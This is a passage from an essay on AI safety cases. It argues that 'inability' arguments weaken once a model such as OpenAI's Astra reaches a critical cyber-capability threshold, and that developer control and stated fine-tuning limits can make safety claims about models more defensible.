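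Cybersecurity followed a similar path within a single month. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on August 7, 2026 that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The argument for releasing Astra has to be that the safeguards prevent people from using it for serious computer attacks, because OpenAI can't argue that the model is incapable of them. More training on security text therefore has no inability argument to overturn, but it could make any failure of the safeguards more harmful.

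Inability arguments remain useful for models and capabilities well below the relevant threshold. Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its thresholds because the model should lack the necessary capabilities. Small models can provide some of the clearest cases. MiST, for example, still scored below chance at recognising vulnerable code after all its later training. That is evidence of inability at one task, and a developer would need similar results on the other tasks in a risk model.

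The argument is also stronger when the developer keeps control of the model. If customers can use the model only through the developer's own service and can't train it further, nobody can train it on specialist text without the developer's knowledge. The developer can then test each change and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take an open model offline after people have copied it, so the original argument has to cover more from the start.

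No published experiment can support a safety claim about an open model that holds "regardless of how it is modified." A narrower claim would be easier to defend. The developer could state how much specialist text and what kind of later training its safety margin covers, and base the figures on experiments in a harmless field where the starting model is similarly weak. People could still train the model beyond the stated amount, but readers would know what the argument assumes and could judge how likely that assumption is to hold.
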